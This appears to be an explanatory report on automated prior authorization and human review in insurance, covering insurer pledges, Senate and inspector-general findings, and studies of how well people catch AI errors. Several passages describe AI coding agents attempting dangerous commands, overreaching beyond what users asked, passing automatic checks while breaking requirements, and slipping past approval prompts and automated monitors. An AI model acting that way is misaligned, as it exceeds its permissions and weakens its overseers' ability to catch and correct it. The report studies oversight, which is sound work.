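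State laws cannot protect all patients, because federal law largely bars states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans and the health plans that large employers fund themselves. The federal government may also try to limit the state laws that do apply. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft legislation that would override many of them. The order cannot itself overturn a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

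### The insurers' pledge

In June 2025 dozens of American health insurers made six voluntary commitments on prior authorization. Two of them together amount to a design that automates only approvals and sets a target for them. The first is that by 2027 "at least 80% of prior authorization approvals will be answered in real-time", which AHIP explains as within minutes. The second is that a licensed, qualified clinician will review every denial "based on medical necessity for clinical factors". A year later, the insurers showed state regulators slides that put the second commitment under the heading "AI Limited to Approvals" (NAIC, *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative*, 2026).

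The 80% target measures speed, so it only approximates a touchless rate, though few people could read a patient's file and reply within minutes all day. It also applies to approvals of complete electronic requests, not to all requests, as AJMC's *FAQ* (2026) points out. Industry leaders describe this scope inconsistently. Becker's *Insurers’ prior authorization commitments, 1 year in* quotes the head of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association promising to address 80% of electronic requests in real time, while AHIP's policy chief, Thornton (2026), described the goal in *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms* as real-time answers to 80% of all complete electronic requests.

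The difference is larger than it sounds. The denial rates below come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which collected large insurers' first mandatory reports. The other columns are calculated by assuming that every refusal takes a clinician more than a few minutes.

| Market, 2025 | Standard requests that insurers denied | Ceiling on real-time answers | Real-time share of requests if 80% of approvals are real-time | Real-time share of approvals needed to answer 80% of requests |
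|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 88% | 70% | 91% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | 14% | 86% | 69% | 93% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace | 18% | 82% | 66% | 98% |

On the marketplace, a target of 80% of requests would leave clinicians almost no time to consider the requests they eventually approved. An insurer that missed the target would have a reason to hurry its refusals too, since a quick refusal also counts as an answer. The written pledge is better in this respect. But the ceilings are only rough, because KFF's figures include incomplete and faxed requests, which insurers probably deny more often. AHIP, counting decisions after final review, reports that its members approve 97% or 98% of requests for medical services, which would put the ceiling much higher.

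When a target measures the share of approvals made in real time, refusing a slower request raises the rate. Suppose an insurer approves 88 of 100 complete electronic requests, 70 of them in real time. Its rate is 70 out of 88, or 79.5%, just under the target. If a clinician refuses one of the 18 slower requests instead of approving it, the rate becomes 70 out of 87, or 80.5%, and the insurer meets the target. It seems unlikely that anybody would refuse treatment for that reason.

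Another commitment is to require prior authorization less often. If the same insurer stops requiring it for 11 requests it always approved at once, its real-time rate drops to 77% (59 of 77), even though 11 patients no longer have to ask.

In AHIP's October 2024 survey, insurers approved about 20% of authorizations for medical services in real time, and doctors submitted 55% of requests electronically. If all the real-time approvals were electronic, and insurers approved electronic requests as often as others, about 37% of electronic approvals happened in real time. The pledge therefore requires that starting rate to at least double, though some of the rise could come from leaving incomplete requests out of the count.

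By April 2026 the insurers reported 11% fewer prior authorizations, a drop of 6.5 million, according to Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026). HealthExec's *Insurance industry boasts 11% reduction in prior authorizations since 2025 reform rollout* noted that this update gave no current figure for real-time approvals. The June slides gave none either. The technology may not be ready, since a November survey found that only one in ten payers was completely ready for the federal electronic requirements due on January 1, 2027 (Heath, *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*, 2026).

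Roll Call's *Major insurers pledge to improve preauthorization* (2025) pointed out that CMS cannot enforce the insurers' pledge. A year later, KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* found that the public dashboards officials had suggested did not exist. Eight signatories had not joined an April 2026 agreement on standard electronic submissions, although one then said it would.

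The promise of clinical review is the easiest to keep, because by AHIP's own account it "reflects existing practices". It does not cover refusals made because a form is incomplete or a hospital is outside the insurer's network, so software can still issue those. KFF Health News describes a Minnesota family whose newborn had a serious heart defect. Their new insurer processed some claims as out-of-network, which left them with more than $4,000 in charges. The pledge would not have required a clinician to review those claims, whether a person or software processed them.

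An approval may not be final. Jocelyn Austin's insurer approved several weeks of inpatient treatment for addiction, then refused to pay after reviewing the records, and the treatment centre billed her for more than $12,000. The approval letters had stated that "authorization is not a guarantee of claim payment", and the insurer said the services did not match what it had authorized. Still, if software approves requests in seconds and the insurer examines them properly only after treatment, the touchless rate for authorizations will look excellent even though patients learn of refusals too late to choose differently.

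### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies then make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who supervises it. Blame for the system's failures also moves from the officials who bought it to the front-line employee who failed to catch them, so the responsible person that supporters of human review want may be responsible only in name.

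Medicare Advantage insurers had to have a professional review refusals on medical grounds, yet in 2025 they reversed 67% of the standard refusals that were appealed, according to KFF. Such a high rate suggests that the first reviews may not have worked well. But KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents, in which case the reviewer could have been right on the evidence at the time.

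Clinicians in an approve-only design can't add wrongful refusals, so supporters can answer that even poor review does no harm to the patients it is meant to protect. This is true only if the insurer would have used the same software without review. In the invented example, good software alone wrongly refused 18 patients. Suppose the promise of human review persuades a regulator to accept worse software that would wrongly refuse 72. If clinicians again correct half of those refusals, 36 patients are still wrongly refused, twice as many as with the good software alone.

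A better reply is that requiring a doctor to decide refusals makes them more expensive. When software can refuse at no cost, an insurer has little reason to approve a doubtful $60 test. If a refusal takes 20 minutes of a doctor's time, approving the test is probably cheaper, so the requirement protects some patients even when the doctor would have agreed with the software. But this protection disappears if doctors can sign refusals in bulk, as Cigna's reportedly did, which is a good reason to prefer Arizona's wording to Nebraska's.

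Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would have it justify doing so and show by experiment that the planned oversight works, with the public able to review both. He does not propose letting software refuse people unsupervised. An insurer could run a similar test by adding requests that independent experts have judged worthy of approval to its clinicians' queue, each with a recommendation to refuse. If the clinicians approved only five out of 50 such requests, the insurer would have little reason to trust their other refusals, and it should stop using the recommendations until it had changed how the clinicians work.

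## Does the human review being cut catch errors?

Cutting review does little harm if reviewers approve almost everything they see, but a lot if they catch most of the errors. The 70% catch rate for the invented insurer's reviewers was an assumption. In four recent experiments with AI agents, people caught on average between 14% and 76% of the errors or unsafe actions that researchers had planted. The rates varied widely because the experiments differed in what reviewers could see, how much they knew about the work and how long they had been doing it.

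### Why reviewers miss errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A reviewer may follow a wrong suggestion, or may overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. In an experiment, 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. A claims system that requires a written reason only when a reviewer overrules the software probably has the same effect.

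Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but it does not fully protect against them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside AI suggestions. The experimenters deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

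*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online gig workers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 3.9% of West Point cadets switched from their first answer to a wrong AI recommendation, compared with 9.0% of the general public. Those rates may be low partly because participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Claims reviewers also do tasks from their own job, so studies of gig workers probably exaggerate how often reviewers defer to software, though the radiologists were doing their own job too.

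Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Approval fatigue comes from volume, so it can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the machine.

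### What a 93% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of those requests. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber took this as evidence that human approval had become "a formality". A rate that high could come from reviewers who read nothing or from attentive reviewers checking a reliable agent.

Let q be the share of requests that deserve refusal, h the share of those that the user refuses, and f the share of harmless requests that the user refuses anyway. Then

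share of requests refused = q × h + (1 − q) × f.

With a 93% approval rate, the left side of the equation is 7%, and the three quantities on the right are unknown. The three cases below are invented, and all three are consistent with that rate.

| Per 1,000 requests | Deserve refusal | Of these, refused | Harmless but refused | Approval rate | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive user, unreliable agent | 70 | 70 | 0 | 93% | 0 |
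| Inattentive user, very unreliable agent | 200 | 40 | 30 | 93% | 160 |
| Inattentive user, reliable agent | 2 | 0 | 70 | 93% | 2 |

If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and a reviewer who approved 93% would be rejecting many safe ones. Dangerous requests do seem to be uncommon. Anthropic had only 52 examples of real overreach for testing an automated replacement for the prompts, because each example required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to record it.

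Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users approved 97% of individual commands but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. The rejected plans do show that users are willing to say no, but a plan also gives them far more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder.

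Measuring h requires knowing which requests were bad. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) recommend planting known errors among otherwise verified cases. They also recommend counting false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score if only misses counted.

### What people catch when researchers plant errors

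Anthropic had a research vendor test whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a dangerous command. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Testers refused six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review after the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped to 89.6%.

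This is a company's study of its own product, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The programmer and blogger Willison pointed out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands, and an earlier version missed 17% of the 52 real examples. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who click through quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

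*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a laboratory study that had 36 participants, who each worked on six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). When they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time, so a department would learn little by asking its reviewers whether they were sure. Time was a better guide, since participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others.

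Scrutiny also seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught half of the hidden defects (12 of 24) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Eleven tasks is a very small sample, but the result is worrying for a system that is usually right, because its reviewers nearly always meet an error after a run of correct cases. More encouragingly, the catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions turned out. Practice may explain some of that rise, but telling reviewers what they missed takes very little effort.

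Even the most attentive reviewer cannot see some errors. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name is ordinary. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) put requests like this to 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions with one of four kinds of prompt.

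| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests caught | Legitimate requests refused | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

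The last column, calculated here from the pooled figures, is the sensitivity index that Gan and Gan use:

d′ = z(share of unsafe requests caught) − z(share of legitimate requests refused),

where z turns a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds of request apart scores zero. Reviewers who merely grew more suspicious would catch more and refuse more, with d′ unchanged. Here it rises, so better evidence improved their judgement. The gap between the last two rows is small enough to be chance, but the gain from the first row to the third is larger, and it took more than twice the time per decision.

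Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, and Hossain and colleagues warn that professionals who rarely see violations may behave differently. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial tasks and proxy measures. None of these catch rates should be applied to a claims department, which would have to plant its own errors to measure how many its reviewers catch.

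### When more escalation lets more through

If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can make the whole system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, mostly chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning that a person should approve them or that nobody should allow them. A language model scored each action's risk, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews and then gets worse. At review number ℓ, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

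r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity C of 25, the chance falls to 50% by the 50th review and reaches its floor of 20% at the 65th.

| Careful reviews available, C | Best escalation rate | Touchless rate at that point | Dangerous actions let through | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 36% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 36% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 28% | 22% | 39% |

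When the reviewer had capacity for 25 careful reviews, 42% of the dangerous actions got through at the best escalation rate. That rose to 57% when the reviewer saw everything, because the extra cases took attention away from the dangerous ones.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no human reviewers. The paper acknowledges that the best rate falls below 100% because of that assumption. The curve also starts from a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers started at a 17% detection rate, so extra cases could reduce detection far less for people like them. The labels are also open to dispute, because three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on which actions were safe.

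Even taken at face value, the simulation is an odd argument for automation, because doubling the reviewer's capacity did more good than choosing the threshold well. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who saw every action let 39% of the danger through, while a reviewer with a capacity of 25 let 42% through at the best possible threshold.

### Whether supervising agents wears down the skill it needs

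Fatigue passes after a night's sleep, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also gradually weakens people's ability to supervise them: "oversight degrades the overseer". To catch an agent's mistake, a person needs to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves. If they only approve an agent's results, the abilities fade, leaving them least prepared for the rare and difficult cases that still need a person. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train models on users' approvals, in which case approvals from tired reviewers would teach an agent to produce work that is easy to approve without careful checking.

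The closest evidence comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies at several centres, all done by doctors working without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so the drop may be due to changes in the patients or the doctors' effort rather than in the doctors' skill.

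Gan and Gan also use a model to show why a sensible organisation might let its reviewers' skill decline. In their simulation, replacing a weak automated checker with an excellent one raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. The organisation then has little reason to pay for practice, and when the checker first fails, its people catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% if it had kept the weak checker.

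In Dissanayake and colleagues' small sample, participants who often used AI agents were no better than others at finding the hidden defects, but those who knew Python well were better. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. These results cast doubt on the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search engine results. They are more persuasive than Mitchell and colleagues' reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions across many steps.

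If that is right, reviewers would have to decide some cases without the software's answer to preserve their skill. Giving them more approvals to click would not be enough. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A claims department could set a similar minimum of unaided decisions, though each one would lower the touchless rate.

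### Review less, review better, or audit

People have drawn three different conclusions from poor catch rates, and only one is simply to review less. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Resilient Cyber, wrote that making people approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Comparing the cost of reviews with the cost of errors can also support reviewing less. In the invented insurer's lowest band, where reviewers were assumed to catch 70% of errors, review paid for itself if an error cost more than $238. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, the break-even cost rises to about $1,225, so an insurer whose errors cost $1,000 each should stop paying for those reviews.

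But reviewers were already missing 194 of the 225 wrong decisions in the band. That is at least as good a reason to have people decide these claims without the software as to release them unchecked. A person who decides a claim without seeing the software's answer may do much better than one who is asked to approve it. Anthropic replaced its prompts with another check, and its experiment supports that replacement rather than going without a check.

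Showing people fewer prompts does not by itself make them review more carefully, although Turan's simulation is consistent with reviewing fewer cases with more care. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions, and blocked 54%. A third group set rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts and blocked 40%, mostly because they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The session took about 11 minutes, so there was little fatigue for fewer prompts to relieve.

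The time saved has to go toward something useful, such as better evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that pointed reviewers of court debt cases to the relevant passages. With it, reviewers were about five percentage points more accurate and over 25% faster. But clearer presentation does not always improve accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of an agent's steps. Their 12 participants found errors faster but were no more accurate overall, and were more confident about the errors they missed.

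Concentrating on fewer cases can even catch fewer errors if those cases are no riskier than the rest. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one figure per draft and all of them when it could look up nine. Nine lookups catch one error if the reviewer uses them all on one faulty draft, and nearly three if it spreads them over nine faulty drafts. This is not direct evidence about a claims team, because people tire and AI reviewers do not. But it suggests that reviewing a few cases carefully works better only when tiredness is a real problem or the escalation score picks out the risky cases. The score will also miss some errors. In the food-benefit simulation described earlier, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met their error target when people reviewed only the cases the AI flagged,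 depending on how many errors it could detect. When people also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, between 25 and 27 met it.

The remaining option is to replace case-by-case review with audits of a sample of decisions. Because an audit comes after the decision, it works better for errors that are easier to undo, such as an overpaid invoice, than for errors like a deleted database. Auditors can miss errors just as reviewers do, so their samples also need planted errors to test whether they catch them. Audits also require records, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited what their agents did.

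None of these conclusions gives an organisation a reason to set a touchless target. Reviewing less makes sense below a certain cost of error, and auditing makes sense while the samples stay clean, but in both cases the evidence determines the touchless rate. The best rate also depends on the number of reviewers. When capacity in Turan's simulation rose from 25 to 50, the safest touchless rate fell from 36% to 28%, so a department held to 36% could not have made full use of the extra people. Both rates are low because two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, and the best rate for routine invoices would be far higher. The best rate can also differ between systems that look equally good. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2%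 of its work and the other 29.6%.

A surge in claims can also raise the touchless rate just when claims need closer review. Suppose an insurer's staff can carefully review 100 claims a day. On a day with 1,000 claims, 90% go untouched. If 2,000 arrive after a hailstorm, 95% go untouched, which meets a 90% touchless target even though storm damage probably needs a closer look than usual. The insurer needs more reviewers that week or has to let some claims wait.

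## Have automation drives weakened review in insurance and public benefits?

The best evidence on whether automation drives have weakened review comes from internal records of American health insurers and official inquiries into two benefit systems that went badly wrong. Experiments can measure how many errors people catch, but not how an organisation treats its reviewers when it wants to save money. The records and inquiries show plenty of pressure to cut costs and, in several cases, very little real review. They contain no clear example of an organisation that set a touchless target and then cut review to meet it. Health insurers sometimes had a financial reason to keep human review, because reviewers also refuse requests.

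### UnitedHealthcare's automatic approvals

For *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers: UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. They focused on post-acute care, which some patients receive for weeks in a nursing facility, rehabilitation centre or long-term hospital after an ordinary hospital stay.

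In March 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those it "force pended", or set aside for people to review. The model took into account how often the company refused the service, the potential for fraud or waste, and how much reviewer time an automatic approval would save. In April the committee heard that early tests had sped up handling and produced "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning a higher rate of refusals. According to the minutes, the rate rose because earlier reviewers had missed evidence against the requests.

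At the next month's meeting, committee members raised the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the Medicare Advantage division. They tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether to change some rules "from auto decision to force pend", which would have sent more requests to human reviewers. The minutes record concern about the cost of human review, as critics of automation would expect, but no target for reducing human review.

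The model could only approve requests. The staff report notes that clinicians still made the refusals, and that those using the software refused more often. They may have been reading better evidence, as the company said. They may also have grown suspicious of any request the software had not approved. Independent clinicians could have distinguished these explanations by rereading a sample of the requests without knowing how the software had sorted them.

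UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-acute care then rose from 8.7% of requests in 2019 to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all care barely changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. Post-acute care is a small part of the total, so a regulator who saw only the overall rate would have had no reason to look further. If post-acute care made up 2% of requests, for example, a rise of 14 percentage points in its refusal rate would add less than 0.3 points to the overall rate.

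The staff report connects the model to these refusals mainly by timing, and other things changed in the same years. Medicare suspended some rules on post-acute care because of the pandemic. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare also began moving this work to naviHealth, a company its parent had bought in 2020. In 2022, naviHealth's first full year in charge, UnitedHealthcare refused 12.6% of requests for admission to nursing facilities, up from 1.4% in 2019. A change of contractor could raise refusals through new criteria or staff instructions, even without automation.

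Humana's experience makes that explanation more plausible. Its refusals of long-term hospital care rose 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals and taught reviewers how to explain a refusal. The Senate staff found no evidence on whether predictive software contributed.

All three insurers objected to the report, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. UnitedHealthcare said the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored Medicare's demand for closer scrutiny of post-acute care. The insurers have consistently denied that AI makes final decisions about care, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) acknowledged in a later letter to UnitedHealthcare.

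### Why CVS kept people on the expensive requests

The CVS documents are more informative about motives because they estimate the savings from both automation and refusal. In October 2022 the company estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital and facility admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. It credited its 225,000 refusals of such admissions with saving $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,100 each, which is about 145 times the estimated saving from an automatic approval.

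An insurer with these costs has little reason to automate a request that a reviewer might refuse. In 2019, CVS tested a model for approving admissions at two settings. "Maximize savings" approved a request automatically only if the saving in labour exceeded the expected cost of approving something that staff would have refused. "Maximize auto-approvals" kept approving requests until the labour savings and the expected cost of mistaken approvals were about equal. On nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests, the share of mistaken approvals was 1.5% under "Maximize savings" and 2.1% under "Maximize auto-approvals". That difference of 0.6 percentage points turned a net saving of about $3.6 million into a loss of more than $400,000.

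For post-acute care, the mistake rate was 5.2% even at the cautious setting. CVS's planners suggested automatically approving only 2.0% of those requests, compared with 12.2% of all Medicare Advantage admissions. CVS first used the model for real decisions in May 2023, and only for nursing facilities. Its other automation already showed the same pattern by late 2022, approving 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other procedures but only 11% of those about admissions and length of stay.

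This resembles Chow's rule for setting a threshold by costs, but CVS counted as a "mistake" only an automatic approval that its staff thought the company should have refused. CVS would not have counted a wrongful refusal by the staff, and if the model had correctly approved a request that the staff would have wrongly refused, CVS would have recorded the approval as a mistake.

In April 2021 a CVS vice president had about a week to identify $19.5 million of savings for the following year's Medicare business. One proposal was to use AI to monitor patients in nursing facilities and shorten their stays. By November, CVS projected that this would save $77.3 million over three years. It planned to create a medical review team and judge it partly by how much stays fell, which would give the team a direct incentive to end care early. CVS ended the AI programme in 2023, and the documents do not show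 how many patients it sent home too soon.

CVS also planned to give its reviewers more work. In January 2019, it expected requests for procedures to rise 16% in the division that handled Medicare Advantage, and the clinical team to shrink from 242 people to 220. Without automation, each reviewer would have had about 28% more requests. Yet one of the main automation projects behind such plans did not start until August 2020, and then covered only a few groups of procedures. Budgeting for savings from software before it works puts pressure on reviewers even without a touchless target.

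The closest thing to an escalation target in these papers is a goal that a CVS manager set in January 2022 for the "MD referral rate", the share of requests sent to a doctor. The manager's superior wanted to reduce only "unnecessary" referrals, but implied that the doctors' refusal rate would show whether the effort had worked. Suppose staff refer 100 requests and doctors refuse 50. If staff stop referring 20 that the doctors would have approved, the refusal rate rises to 62.5%. Doctors could produce almost the same rate by refusing 13 more of the original 100, so a higher rate would not show whether staff were choosing referrals better or doctors were judging requests more harshly.

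CVS replied that the report significantly misrepresented its practices, and that many of the documents were outdated, drafts or part of internal deliberations. The Senate staff themselves found that CVS's refusal rate for post-acute care had stayed fairly stable. But the number of such requests it subjected to review grew by 57.5% over three years, while enrolment rose by roughly 40%.

### The inspector general's reports of June 2026

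The Senate report showed that refusals had increased, but not whether they were wrong. Two June 2026 reports from the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) come closer to answering that question. They cover requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers decided in June 2024.

According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to a nursing facility. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of those refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals and reversed its decision in 99.7% of them, Healthcare Dive reported. Without UnitedHealth's appeals, the overall reversal rate would still be about 92%.

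Of all nursing-facility refusals, 18% were appealed, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all refusals. Because the other 82% were never appealed, the share that the insurers would have reversed on request could be anything from 17% to 99%. It is probably not at the top of that range, because stronger cases are more likely to be appealed.

A reversal rate of 99.7% is also hard to interpret because it may mean that nearly every appealed refusal was wrong, or that UnitedHealthcare approved almost any request once somebody objected. In the second case, the reversals don't show which refusals were mistakes. Either explanation reflects badly on the company, which apparently refused care and was then unwilling to defend the refusals. A third possible explanation is missing paperwork, which AHIP blamed for many refusals. HHS OIG said that its data could not show which refusals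 were improper.

UnitedHealth Group did not comment on the day the reports came out, according to Snowbeck (2026) in *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*. In May, its insurance business had announced that it would stop requiring approval for 30% of the services that then needed it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to the company in July, pointing out that its refusal rate for nursing facilities had risen from 12.6% in 2022 to 12.9% in June 2024. A difference of 0.3 points between a whole year and a single month is too small to show a trend, but it suggests that the steep rise before 2022 had levelled off without reversing.

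The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers the more expensive facilities. The table combines that report's results with details from Snowbeck and Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The last column covers nH Predict, naviHealth's algorithm for estimating how long a patient will need care, and relies on a sworn company statement in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

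| Type of facility, June 2024 | UnitedHealthcare refused | naviHealth refused, for all its clients | Appealed refusals reversed, all 19 insurers | Does naviHealth use nH Predict there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facility | 12.9% | 14% | 95% | Yes |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 66% | 68% | 43% | No |
| Long-term hospital | 71% | 73% | 36% | No |

Refusal rates are highest for the two kinds of facility where the company says it does not use the algorithm, so something else must explain those rates, such as the insurers' criteria or the price of the care. HHS OIG found higher refusal rates under for-profit contracts than non-profit ones, and suggested that financial incentives might be part of the reason. Such incentives would affect decisions whether people or software made them.

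### naviHealth's target for agreement

The strongest evidence that a numerical target weakened review comes from naviHealth, though the target was not for the touchless rate. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the company for the medical news site STAT in a series of articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. According to the articles, the company's nH Predict algorithm compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million earlier patients, then predicts the length of stay and a discharge date.

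According to the reporters' summary of their work, *Denied by AI* (Online Journalism Awards), the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Employees told the reporters that they had to follow the predictions almost exactly or risk being fired, although the company had repeatedly said that the algorithm was only a guide.

A 1% margin leaves little room for judgement. If the algorithm predicts 16.6 days for each of 100 patients, their stays can exceed the predictions by only 16.6 days in total, or about four hours each on average. A single patient who needed three more weeks would exceed that total, and staff could then meet the target only by sending other patients home earlier than predicted.

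In 2019, naviHealth's algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, a naviHealth client called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A medical director at naviHealth had cited the prediction as support for ending her coverage. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed payment for more than three further weeks. The case shows how a doctor's involvement can add little to a prediction, though one case that reached a judge cannot establish how often such mistakes happened.

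naviHealth told STAT that it did not use the tool to decide coverage, and that it helped inform families and carers about a patient's likely needs. It has not published a study of how well the predictions work. UnitedHealthcare also told the Senate staff that the algorithm did not decide admissions, although STAT reported that the company used it for those as well. This distinction affects how to read the refusal figures. The rise from 8.7% to 22.7% concerns requests for admission, whereas the 1% target concerned when to end a stay. The refusal series therefore cannot measure the harm that the target may have done.

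Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and the case may resolve some of these questions. The judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that the company broke its contracts, which promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluates and pays its care coordinators and medical directors, and documents on the projected savings from naviHealth. It did not order the company to produce the algorithm's source code. The company maintains that medical directors make every coverage decision.

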